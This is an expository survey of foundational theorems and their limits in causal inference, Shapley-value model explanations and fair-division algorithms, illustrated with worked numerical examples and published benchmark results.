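Pearl conjectured that the three rules could derive a formula for every identifiable effect. Two teams proved this independently in 2006, though the online editions of their papers date from 2012. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) gives an algorithm that groups variables linked by hidden common causes, calculates each group's contribution, and returns a formula or reports failure. Every step follows from the second and third rules and ordinary probability, so the first rule is redundant. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012)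 extends the result to effects within a subgroup, such as students with a particular test score.

Practitioners can use a computer to determine, from a graph and a list of recorded variables, whether the data are enough to calculate an effect and, if so, how. If the computer finds no formula, none exists, so researchers can stop looking and either collect different data or add an assumption.

The proof that the do-calculus is complete covers specific kinds of data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) gives the first general definition of completeness for the do-calculus and confirms the earlier results under it. The paper also proves that completeness fails when researchers combine arbitrary datasets that each cover only some of the variables. In its counterexample, the joint distributions of three pairs of variables determine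 that of a fourth pair, but the do-calculus rules cannot derive it. With fragmented data, failing to find a derivation therefore does not prove that an effect is unidentifiable.

### Axioms for counterfactuals

A counterfactual concerns one case, such as whether Ben, who failed without tutoring, would have passed with it. Researchers write Yₓ(u) for the value Y would take for person u if someone set X to x. David Galles and Pearl showed in 1998 that three properties hold in every causal model in which each intervention has a single outcome:

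- **Effectiveness:** if we set X to x, then X equals x.
- **Composition:** if tutoring would make Ben practise five hours a week, then tutoring Ben and also requiring five hours of practice gives the same exam result as tutoring alone.
- **Reversibility:** if setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y equals y without either intervention. The property matters only for models with feedback, because it follows from composition when the graph has no loops.

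Joseph Halpern (not the Halpern of the social choice papers) proved that these properties are complete when combined with some basic logical axioms. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2014), he also points out that Galles and Pearl's completeness result for models without loops holds only if the order of the variables is fixed in advance.

The axioms hold in every such model, so they can't help anyone choose between models. A model in which tutoring helps Ben and one in which it harms him both satisfy them. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) uses the axioms to expose faulty software instead, by turning them into tests for programs that edit images. For example, a program should return the same image when asked to change nothing. A program that passes the tests could still have learned the wrong causes.

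### What the theorems take for granted

The calculation for the school assumed that grades were the only common cause of tutoring and passing. Suppose instead that tutoring has no effect, but motivation raises a student's chance of passing by 30 percentage points. If two thirds of the tutored students and one third of the others were motivated at each level of grades, the table would be the same. Data from more students could not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same percentages.

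Statisticians call the missing assumption unconfoundedness, which means that treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, describe it as "fundamentally untestable". A missing arrow in a causal graph can imply an independence that data could contradict, but the school's graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independence to test.

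The theorems also require positivity, which means every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring. If no student with high grades had accepted tutoring, the formula would need a pass rate that nobody had observed. Researchers can check positivity in the data, unlike unconfoundedness.

A further assumption is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose the exam always passes the best 680 students. Tutoring can help one student overtake another, but if everyone were tutored, 680 would still pass, not the predicted 740. Researchers running a randomized trial within the school would not detect this unless they varied how many students received tutoring.

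### Effects that cancel out

So far the researcher has supplied the graph. Causal discovery methods try to learn it from data, which requires another assumption. Suppose that one unit of exercise lowers weight by 0.4 units directly but raises appetite by 0.8, and that one unit of appetite raises weight by 0.5. The indirect effect raises weight by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 units, so the two effects cancel and exercise is uncorrelated with weight.

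The PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, removes the link between any two variables that it finds to be independent, so its output would show no effect of exercise on weight. Exercise and weight become correlated once appetite is known, so the algorithm would draw arrows from both into appetite. The arrow between weight and appetite would then point the wrong way, even with unlimited data.

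Faithfulness is the assumption that such coincidences don't occur, so that every independence in the data follows from the graph. The usual defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero if effect sizes vary continuously. But with a limited sample, an algorithm can't distinguish a tiny correlation from none. Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes therefore defined a stronger condition in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012). It requires every correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero, including those that appear only after conditioning on other variables, to exceed some threshold λ.

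*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) measured how often this condition fails in random networks of 10 variables, each linked to two others on average, with effect sizes spread evenly between −1 and 1. The condition failed in nearly all networks when λ was 0.1, in about 90% when it was 0.01 and in about 70% when it was 0.001. For comparison, reducing the usual margin of error for a correlation to 0.01 takes roughly 38,000 observations.

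Their theorems show why the shape of the network matters. The table applies their formulas to 10 variables with λ at 0.01.

| Network | Smallest possible share of failures |
|---|---|
| A tree, with one route between any two variables | 9% |
| A single ring | 37% |
| Eight parallel routes from one variable to another | over 99.9% |

A tree has only one route between any two variables, so effects cannot cancel and failures come only from weak effects. Each additional route gives effects more ways to cancel. Requiring every direct effect to be large helped in sparse networks but made almost no difference in dense ones.

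These shares depend on how the researchers drew the effect sizes, and nobody knows the right distribution for real systems. A failure can also mean only one wrong arrow. Even so, the probability-zero argument is little reassurance for any dataset of ordinary size.

### Simulations that leaked the answer

Because researchers rarely know the true graph of a real system, they usually test discovery methods on simulated data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that common simulations accidentally reveal the causal order through the variables' variances. Effects inherit variation from their causes and add their own, so variance tends to grow from cause to effect. For example, if A has a variance of 1, and B equals 1.5 times A plus independent noise with a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. In the paper's simulated networks, on average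 over 94% of directed paths led from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one.

A deliberately simple method sorts variables by variance and then uses regression to choose each one's causes from those earlier in the order. It matched the leading methods, including NOTEARS and GOLEM, which fit the whole graph by continuous optimisation. When all the variables were rescaled to the same variance, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the graph.

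In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Recording A in centimetres instead of metres would multiply its variance by 10,000, and a method that relied on variance would then reverse the arrow. The high scores on simulated data were therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would work on real data, where nobody can assume that the units reveal the causal order.

Newer methods may also benefit from leakage, because developers pretrain them on many simulated systems, which may resemble the test. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 discovery methods using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A pretrained model called FoundCause did best on simulated data, with 0.62 out of 1, but scored only 0.21 across 13 real datasets. Without data from interventions, the highest score on the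 real datasets was 0.39, by another pretrained model, CDFM. Any errors in their published graphs may explain some of the drop.

### Tests on devices and cells

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel, to provide real data with a known causal graph. Researchers can set parts of each device directly, and the team used such interventions to validate each device's causal graph.

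Some methods transfer to these devices. *CDFM* (2026) reports that a model trained only on simulations performed strongly on a chamber, which fits its first place on Li and colleagues' real datasets. *FADO* (2026) describes a test in which the graph was given. One sensor in the light tunnel had a correlation of 0.90 with the outcome but no effect on it. Adjustment with the published graph correctly gave the sensor little weight, while a method based on Shapley values, which the next section covers, ranked it first. The test was easy for adjustment because the device sets its controls at random and so has no hidden common causes.

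Gene regulation is harder to infer, even though biologists can use CRISPR to suppress one gene and measure how the others respond, which should help reveal what regulates what. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested six methods, five of them on simulated data. With 10 simulated genes and no measurement noise, the best two scored about 0.9 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding false arrows. On data from melanoma cells, performance was unreliable. The researchers had no true graph for these cells, so they compared predictions with the observed responses and with databases of known regulation.

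An earlier benchmark, CausalBench, used more than 200,000 measurements from cells in which genes had been suppressed. According to the summary in *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration*, methods that used these interventions did not significantly outperform methods that ignored them, although in theory they should have.

Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*, looked for the cause by adding one problem at a time to simulated cells. The best causal methods scored above 0.94 out of 1 on clean data. They stayed ahead under the most severe form of six of the seven problems, although hidden common causes brought all the methods' scores close together. The seventh problem was dropout, in which the equipment records an active gene as zero. When dropout was heavy, plain correlation did best.

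The high scores on clean data may partly reflect the leak that Reisach and colleagues found, because every simulated gene had the same amount of noise and the study's version of one causal method used variances to order the genes. The finding that dropout hurts performance is probably sounder, because it comes from comparing each method with its own performance on clean data.

### Comparisons with randomized experiments

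When researchers supply the assumptions themselves, the best test is to compare an effect estimated without an experiment with the result of a randomized experiment. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American programme that provided up to a year of work experience to people with very poor job prospects. The experiment showed that the programme raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. The resulting estimates varied widely and were often large and negative.

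Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with modern methods on a much-studied subset of the men, using two survey comparison groups, CPS and PSID. They also tried "trimmed" samples, which leave out people with no close counterpart in the other group.

| | CPS | PSID |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | $1,794 | $1,794 |
| Raw difference from the survey group | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Modern adjustments | All positive, several close to the experiment | $4 to $2,420 |
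| Experiment, trimmed sample | $1,911 | $306 |
| Modern adjustments, trimmed sample | Close to the experiment | All negative |

Adjustment removed most of a very large bias, and with the CPS group it came close to the right answer. Imbens and Xu warn against taking much comfort from this. They ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. They tested for an effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began, and every method found a large negative one. The test had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment, so it doesn't prove that the main estimates are biased, but it gives no support to unconfoundedness. With LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern estimates were also negative.

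The methods were also worse at estimating effects for particular kinds of people. In the full CPS sample, the average estimated effect was close to the experiment's, but estimates for individual participants ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. With the experimental control group, they ranged from −$236 to $3,817.

Richer data don't necessarily solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 large advertising experiments at Facebook to test two methods on the kind of data that advertising platforms routinely log. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which the advertisements increased an action.

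| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method's median was about three to five times the experimental median. This is probably because the platform chooses who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, using more information than its logs capture. The experiments exposed the error, but an advertiser without an experiment would have seen only a precise estimate from a method with good theoretical guarantees.

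### Imbens and Pearl on causal graphs

Economists mostly use a different notation, potential outcomes, which gives each person one outcome with treatment and another without it. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, Imbens (2019) argues that this notation suits empirical economics better than graphs do, partly because economists often rely on assumptions that a graph doesn't display, and partly because the literature on graphs has few convincing applications to realistic economic problems.

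A lottery for tutoring places illustrates the first point. Suppose 60% of winners and 20% of losers get tutoring, and 70% of winners and 66% of losers pass. If a hidden factor affects both tutoring and passing, the graph alone doesn't identify the effect of tutoring. But if we also assume that winning never makes anyone avoid tutoring, then the lottery moved 40% of students into tutoring. It raised the overall pass rate by 4 points, so tutoring raised the pass rate of those students by 4/0.4 = 10 points. Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved the general result in 1994. A "not identifiable" result from the do-calculus therefore applies only to the assumptions in the graph and the effect the researcher asked about.

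Pearl replied on his blog in January 2020 that the two approaches are logically equivalent and that researchers can add assumptions like the one about the lottery to the equations behind a graph. He argued that graphs have an advantage because they let people see which causes they are assuming away, while few people can judge directly whether a treatment is independent of potential outcomes.

The counterfactual axioms support Pearl's claim that potential outcomes and causal models are equivalent, since the same axioms govern both. Imbens's complaint about applications is empirical, so a proof of equivalence doesn't answer it. LaLonde couldn't have learned from either notation whether the survey groups differed from the trainees in some unrecorded way.

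## Find what a uniqueness theorem leaves open: Shapley values

The method that gave first place to a sensor that had no effect in the light-tunnel test uses the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a total among the people who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 and proved that it is the only one that satisfies four reasonable axioms. Researchers now use it to divide a model's prediction among the model's inputs, and they often cite this uniqueness theorem as their reason. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls the Shapley value the "de facto standard" for explaining complex models.

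### Four axioms and a shared pipe

Suppose three farms along a road share a water pipe. A pipe that reaches Ash costs $6,000, one that continues to Birch costs $12,000, and one that goes all the way to Cedar costs $21,000. The cost of serving any group is the price of a pipe to its furthest member. The axioms for dividing the bill are:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two players pay the same if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them.
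- **Null player:** a player who adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the players share two projects, each player's share of the combined bill is the sum of their shares of the separate bills.

Under the Shapley value, each farm pays the cost it adds when the farms join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
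| Ash, Birch, Cedar | $6,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Ash, Cedar, Birch | $6,000 | 0 | $15,000 |
| Birch, Ash, Cedar | 0 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | 0 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Cedar, Ash, Birch | 0 | 0 | $21,000 |
| Cedar, Birch, Ash | 0 | 0 | $21,000 |
| **Average** | **$2,000** | **$5,000** | **$14,000** |

In general, if v(S) is the value of group S and there are n players, player i gets

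φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i.

The pipe example also shows why the axioms leave only one answer. The bill covers three stretches. All three farms need the first, so by efficiency and symmetry each pays $2,000 of its $6,000. Ash is a null player for the second, so Birch and Cedar pay $3,000 each. Only Cedar needs the third, so it pays the full $9,000. By additivity, each farm's total is the sum of its shares, as in the table. The same argument covers every other case, because any v that gives the empty group a value of zero can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such stretches, each needed by some group of players, though some stretches may have negative costs.

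Without additivity, the answer is no longer unique. Splitting the bill equally among everyone who isn't a null player would charge each farm $7,000 and satisfy the other three axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. Additivity makes sense for two real bills, since the total each farm pays shouldn't depend on whether the farms settle the bills together.

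### What a model predicts without a feature

To explain a prediction with Shapley values, researchers treat the model's input features as players and the prediction as the total to be divided among them. They then need v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. A model that expects ten features usually can't produce an output from three, so researchers have to define what that output would be. This definition is called the value function.

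SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fills in the missing features with values from data and averages the model's outputs. The average can be marginal, drawing the missing values regardless of the known ones, or conditional, using only cases that match the known ones.

The two can disagree even about a very simple model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with two features that are always equal. To put the example in terms of loans, suppose a lender's model gives a score of 1 to applicants with high incomes and 0 to the rest. The data also include postcode, which the model ignores. Half the applicants have high incomes and live in rich postcodes, and the other half have low incomes and live in poor ones. The table shows explanations of a high-income applicant's score.

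| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no features known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with income known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with postcode known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of postcode** | **0** | **0.25** |

Both columns satisfy all four axioms. The conditional version credits postcode, which the model never uses, but this doesn't violate the null player axiom. That axiom is about v, and under conditional averaging postcode changes v because it reveals the applicant's income. Shapley's theorem doesn't specify how v should relate to the model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists several value functions in use and concludes that their different results make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason to choose any one of them.

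They also proved a uniqueness theorem for a value function that replaces missing features with their values in one chosen baseline case. The theorem needs further axioms. One set singles out this baseline method, while another singles out Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the case being explained. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, the baseline method credits x₁ with 170 and x₂ with 46, while Integrated Gradients credits them with 180 and 36.

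### Marginal or conditional

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal average on causal grounds. The inputs cause the model's output, however they affect one another in the outside world, so dropping a feature should mean intervening on the others and letting it vary as usual. On this view, postcode should get zero credit. Someone investigating discrimination may want it to get some. Kumar and colleagues point out that credit for an unused feature can help expose a proxy, as when a lender avoids using race but relies on something that closely tracks it.

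Shapley values based on conditional averages can give credit to features that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model ignored seven of the ten features, yet all seven received credit. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical credit. The noise had made each patient's value for every feature unique, so knowing any one value identified the patient and therefore the prediction.

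Conditional values also depend on which columns count as players. If the lender's data contained a second copy of the postcode, income's share would fall from 1/4 to 1/6, even though the model and the applicants were the same. Paraphrases caused a similar problem for the Borda rule.

Marginal averages avoid both problems but require the model's output for cases that can't exist. If a model uses a room's length, width and area, marginal averaging can involve running it on a room of 3 by 4 metres with an area of 50 square metres. Training gives no reason to expect sensible outputs there. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases, so that SHAP made the models look fair.

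According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), SHAP's creators now favour the marginal version, and the most widely used software computes it. Conditional methods are still used, for example in the *shapr* package (2025).

Choosing one kind of average still leaves the choice of background data open. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the model x₁ − x₂² for a person whose x₂ is 4, with independent features, so that marginal and conditional averages agree. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background data, the Shapley value of x₂ is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the value is +12. In both cases, raising x₂ would lower this person's score.

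### Questions that attributions cannot answer

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) tested whether attributions can answer specific questions about a model, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score (recourse) or whether the score responds to something that should be irrelevant, like the background of a photograph (spurious features). They proved that methods satisfying completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at such questions. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and linearity extends additivity to weighted sums of models. The result covers both SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

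An example with one feature shows the reason. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and consider two models:

- The rising model's score is x.
- The falling model's score is 7 − x when x is below 4, and 12 − x otherwise.

Both models average 5 and give a score of 6 to a person with x = 6. Completeness therefore requires the same attribution, +1, in both cases. But raising x to 7 would increase the person's score to 7 under the rising model and reduce it to 5 under the falling one. A decision rule that uses only the +1 must treat the two models alike. If it recommends raising x 90% of the time under the rising model, it does the same under the falling model, where the advice is wrong. The proof uses linearity to extend this to models with many features.

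The argument requires a class of models flexible enough to include both kinds, and neural networks easily meet this condition. It also requires background data outside the range the user is asking about, because a change in the falling model's behaviour below 4 keeps its average at 5.

Like the other impossibility results, this one is about the worst case, and a trained model might never contain such a jump. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing on the recourse and spurious-feature questions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) later found a similar problem inside language models. It compared SHAP's scores for a model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly, and most of the associations were no longer statistically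 significant after a correction for the number of tests. Agreement between attribution methods also didn't predict agreement with the measured effects.

Bilodeau and colleagues instead propose changing the feature, running the model again and recording the result. In the example, one query at x = 7 is enough. Testing behaviour across a whole neighbourhood takes more queries, but these need little compute for a small model. By comparison, an exact Shapley calculation with 15 features has to evaluate 32,768 subsets. The approach requires access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant seldom has.

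### Where the Shapley value fits

These criticisms of the Shapley value don't apply where v already has a meaning. Each group of farms has a real cost, so the farmers can dispute the axioms without having to invent the numbers. Some statistical uses come close. An analyst who wants to divide a regression's accuracy among its predictors can refit it on every subset S and take v(S) to be the share of variance that the fit explains.

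SHAP also works well on additive models, in which each feature contributes separately. With marginal averaging, a feature's Shapley value is its contribution minus the average of that contribution. If a model adds $20 of rent per square metre, a flat 10 square metres larger than average gets +$200 for size, whatever its other features. The formula is less helpful when features interact. Kumar and colleagues show that if a score is the product of several independent features that each average zero, they all receive equal credit, however different their values are.

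Some of the harshest criticism assumes that users want to know something Shapley values don't measure. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some true-or-false functions, features irrelevant to a prediction can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. A feature is relevant in this sense if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values are enough to fix the prediction. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats such sets and Shapley values as two equally valid kinds of explanation. Shapley values average a feature's influence over many altered inputs, while a minimal set shows which features are enough to fix the prediction for the input being explained. The proof refutes the use of Shapley values to find minimal sets, but Shapley's axioms don't guarantee that the values can be used that way.

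*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that both versions of SHAP credit "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose a thermometer's reading drifts and a second device measures only the drift. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, even though drift is unrelated to temperature. Crediting the second device is correct if the explanation is meant to show which inputs the model uses, but misleading if it is meant to show which inputs are associated with temperature.

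### Guarantees that start from the question

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that an explanation is a statistic, a summary of a complicated function, and that researchers should say which human question it answers. Two theoretical papers from overlapping teams in Tübingen follow this approach.

Scientists commonly average the size of a feature's SHAP values over their data and drop the feature if the average is small. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model that depends on a feature even though its marginal SHAP value is zero for every real case. As a small example of the same problem, suppose farmers plant each of four crop varieties in only two seasons, and a model predicts the yields below. The combinations in bold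 occur equally often, and the others never occur.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety A | **2** | **2** | 6 | 6 |
| Variety B | 0 | **4** | **4** | 0 |
| Variety C | 6 | 6 | **2** | **2** |
| Variety D | **4** | 0 | 0 | **4** |

In real plantings the prediction depends only on the variety: 2 for A and C, 4 for B and D. For variety A in winter, learning the variety first raises the average prediction by 1, from 3 overall to 4 for A. Learning the variety after the season lowers it by 1, from winter's average of 3 to 2. The Shapley value of variety is the average of these two changes, which is zero. The same calculation gives zero for every real planting, so season gets all the credit even though it doesn't affect the prediction for any of them.

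The fix is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the average includes the impossible combinations. Variety's average then rises from 0 to 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average after shuffling is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A version of the theorem also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, regardless of how accurately it estimates the true values.

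The bound is hard to meet. With 10 features, the average must be 0.0001 or less to guarantee an error below 0.01. The error is also averaged over the shuffled data, so it can be much larger on real cases if they make up a small part of the shuffled combinations. And a large average doesn't prove that a feature is needed. In the loan example, income would have a large average even though postcode could replace it for every real applicant. The researchers say that better methods exist for choosing features, and offer theirs to people who already use SHAP to do so.

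*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) asks more generally whether an explanation tells the user anything about the model's other predictions. It counts an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample that the explained prediction alone leaves possible. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP with marginal averaging is uninformative. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with it. A deep enough tree can fit any pattern of predictions on a random sample using tiny regions that avoid those cases. The result holds even for additive models built from such trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to the explained case exactly.

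SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth. The proof for depth K relies on samples of about 2^K cases, or 64 for depth 6, which is enough to use up all the tree's leaves. But many practical models add up a large number of shallow trees, and 100 trees of depth 6 may be equivalent to a single tree of depth 600, for which no real sample would be large enough. Being informative is also a low standard, since SHAP meets it by ruling out just one unlikely pattern.

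Users can apply these theorems only if they know how the explanation was produced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) provides a checklist for reporting the features, the value function, the background data and any sampling error. Sampling matters because most software estimates Shapley values from random subsets and background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that the values are unique in principle once the model, the case and the value function are fixed, but in practice this randomness can produce several different explanations of the same prediction.

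## Check whether people value what the axiom guarantees: fair division

SHAP disappoints users who want to know something that its axioms don't cover. An algorithm that divides goods, rent or chores can disappoint people in the same way, even if the division is fair by a mathematical definition. Fair division is a good field for studying this problem, because the people who receive a share can judge whether it is fair, and researchers have asked them.

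### Dividing a piano, a rug and a clock

Suppose Iris and Jonas inherit three items, and each distributes 100 points among them.

| | Piano | Rug | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| Jonas | 60 | 25 | 15 |

Most of the theory assumes additive values, which means that a bundle of items is worth the sum of its parts. Three axioms are common:

- **Proportionality:** each of n people gets a bundle worth at least 1/n of what they think everything is worth.
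- **Envy-freeness:** nobody values another person's bundle more than their own.
- **Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1):** if one person envies another, taking some single item out of the other's bundle would end the envy.

No division of these items is proportional or envy-free. Both people think the piano is worth more than half the total, so whoever doesn't get it receives less than half and envies the other. EF1 is always achievable, for example by having people take turns picking items, although this can miss trades that would help both people.

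The maximum Nash welfare rule chooses the division with the highest product of the values people place on their own shares. Giving everything to one person makes the product zero, which leaves six divisions to compare.

| Iris gets | Jonas gets | Iris's value | Jonas's value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Piano** | **Rug, clock** | **65** | **40** | **2,600** |
| Piano, rug | Clock | 95 | 15 | 1,425 |
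| Piano, clock | Rug | 70 | 25 | 1,750 |
| Rug, clock | Piano | 35 | 60 | 2,100 |
| Rug | Piano, clock | 30 | 75 | 2,250 |
| Clock | Piano, rug | 5 | 85 | 425 |

The rule gives Iris the piano and Jonas the rest. Jonas envies Iris, but wouldn't if she didn't have the piano, so the division satisfies EF1. The division with the highest total, 110 points, also gives Iris the rug. That violates EF1, because even without the piano, Iris would have the rug, worth 25 points to Jonas, while he would have only the clock, worth 15 to him.

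*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019, first presented in 2016) proved that with additive values the rule always satisfies EF1 and Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality means that no other division would help someone without hurting anyone else. When everyone gets something they value, it follows directly, because any such improvement would raise the product that the rule maximises.

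For EF1, let v₁ and v₂ be two people's values, and A₁ and A₂ their bundles. Suppose the first person would still envy the second after the removal of any one item. Among the items in A₂ that the first person values, take the item g with the lowest ratio v₂(g)/v₁(g). This ratio can't exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, so

v₂(g)/v₁(g) ≤ v₂(A₂)/v₁(A₂).

Because the envy would survive the loss of g,

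v₁(A₁) + v₁(g) < v₁(A₂).

Multiplying the two inequalities gives

v₂(g) × [v₁(A₁) + v₁(g)] < v₁(g) × v₂(A₂),

which is exactly the condition for the product to rise when g moves to the first person. The original division therefore didn't have the highest product. In the division with the highest total, for instance, moving the piano to Jonas raises the product from 1,425 to 2,250.

*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that the rule is also the only welfarist rule that satisfies EF1. A welfarist rule judges a division only by how much value each person gets. The result still holds if the axiom allows the removal of any fixed number of items instead of one. But the rule guarantees EF1 only when values are additive, and Iris's wouldn't be if she wanted the rug only to put under the piano. Caragiannis and colleagues show that for some kinds of non-additive values, there may be no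 division that satisfies both EF1 and Pareto optimality.

### A guarantee that held and a user who objected

In November 2014 a team at Carnegie Mellon University launched Spliddit, a free website that divides goods, rent and credit for joint work. In *Spliddit*, Goldman and Procaccia (2014) say they chose one algorithm for each task, partly so that they could explain the fairness guarantees clearly. Users of the site saw what each result guaranteed but not how the algorithm worked. The site attracted 100,000 users in less than two and a half years, according to *Spliddit* (2017), an article in the magazine XRDS.

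The first algorithm for goods searched for an envy-free division, then for a proportional one. If neither existed, it searched for one that gave each person their maximin share, which is the most they could secure by sorting the items into one bundle per person and taking the worst bundle. Among the divisions that met the strongest of these standards that could be met, it chose the one with the highest total points.

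In January 2016 a user who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture among four brothers tested Spliddit on a simple case, in which three people each gave 200 points to each of five items. Spliddit gave three items to one person and one to each of the others, and the user asked why. Any way of sorting five items into three bundles leaves a bundle with at most one item, so each person's maximin share was 200 points, and everyone received at least that, as guaranteed. The algorithm's last step maximizes total points, but every division had the same total, so this step did not favour a more even one.

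Maximum Nash welfare gives two people two items each and the third person one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. EF1 also rules out the division that the user questioned. Spliddit adopted the new rule in May 2016, although among three people it guarantees each person only half of their maximin share, while the old algorithm guaranteed at least two thirds. But on 1,281 real problems from the site, Caragiannis and colleagues found that the new rule gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time, and never gave anyone less than three quarters of it.

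### Choosing among envy-free rents

To divide rent, Spliddit asks each tenant to split the total among the rooms according to what each room is worth to them. A tenant's benefit from a room is the value they gave it minus its price. An assignment of rooms and prices is envy-free if no tenant would benefit more from another room.

Unlike indivisible goods, rent can always be divided without envy, usually in many ways. Suppose Kim and Lena rent an apartment for $1,000. Kim values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, while Lena values each at $500. If Kim takes the large room, any price for it between $500 and $700 is envy-free.

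| Price of large room | Price of small room | Kim's benefit | Lena's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | $200 | $0 |
| $600 | $400 | $100 | $100 |
| $700 | $300 | $0 | $200 |

*Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2016) gives a more extreme example. Three tenants share a rent of $3, and each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Charging one tenant the full $3 and the others nothing is envy-free.

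Gal and colleagues recommend the maximin solution, the envy-free solution that makes the smallest benefit as large as possible. They proved that it also minimises the gap between the largest and smallest benefits among all envy-free solutions. For Kim and Lena, it sets the price of the large room at $600. The algorithm first assigns rooms to maximise their total value to the tenants, then uses linear programming to find the prices. Spliddit has used the maximin solution since April 2015.

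On about 1,300 real problems with two to four tenants, the maximin solution narrowed the gap between the best-off and worst-off tenants by an average of 9% of the total rent, compared with an envy-free solution that a solver had found without any further goal. It also raised the lowest benefit by 4% of the rent.

They then invited 344 past users to judge both solutions for their own apartments, and 46 took part. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the other tenants' names and altered their values by up to 15%. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

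| | Arbitrary envy-free solution | Maximin solution |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own outcome | 3.19 | 4.27 |
| Fairness to the other tenants | 2.82 | 4.15 |

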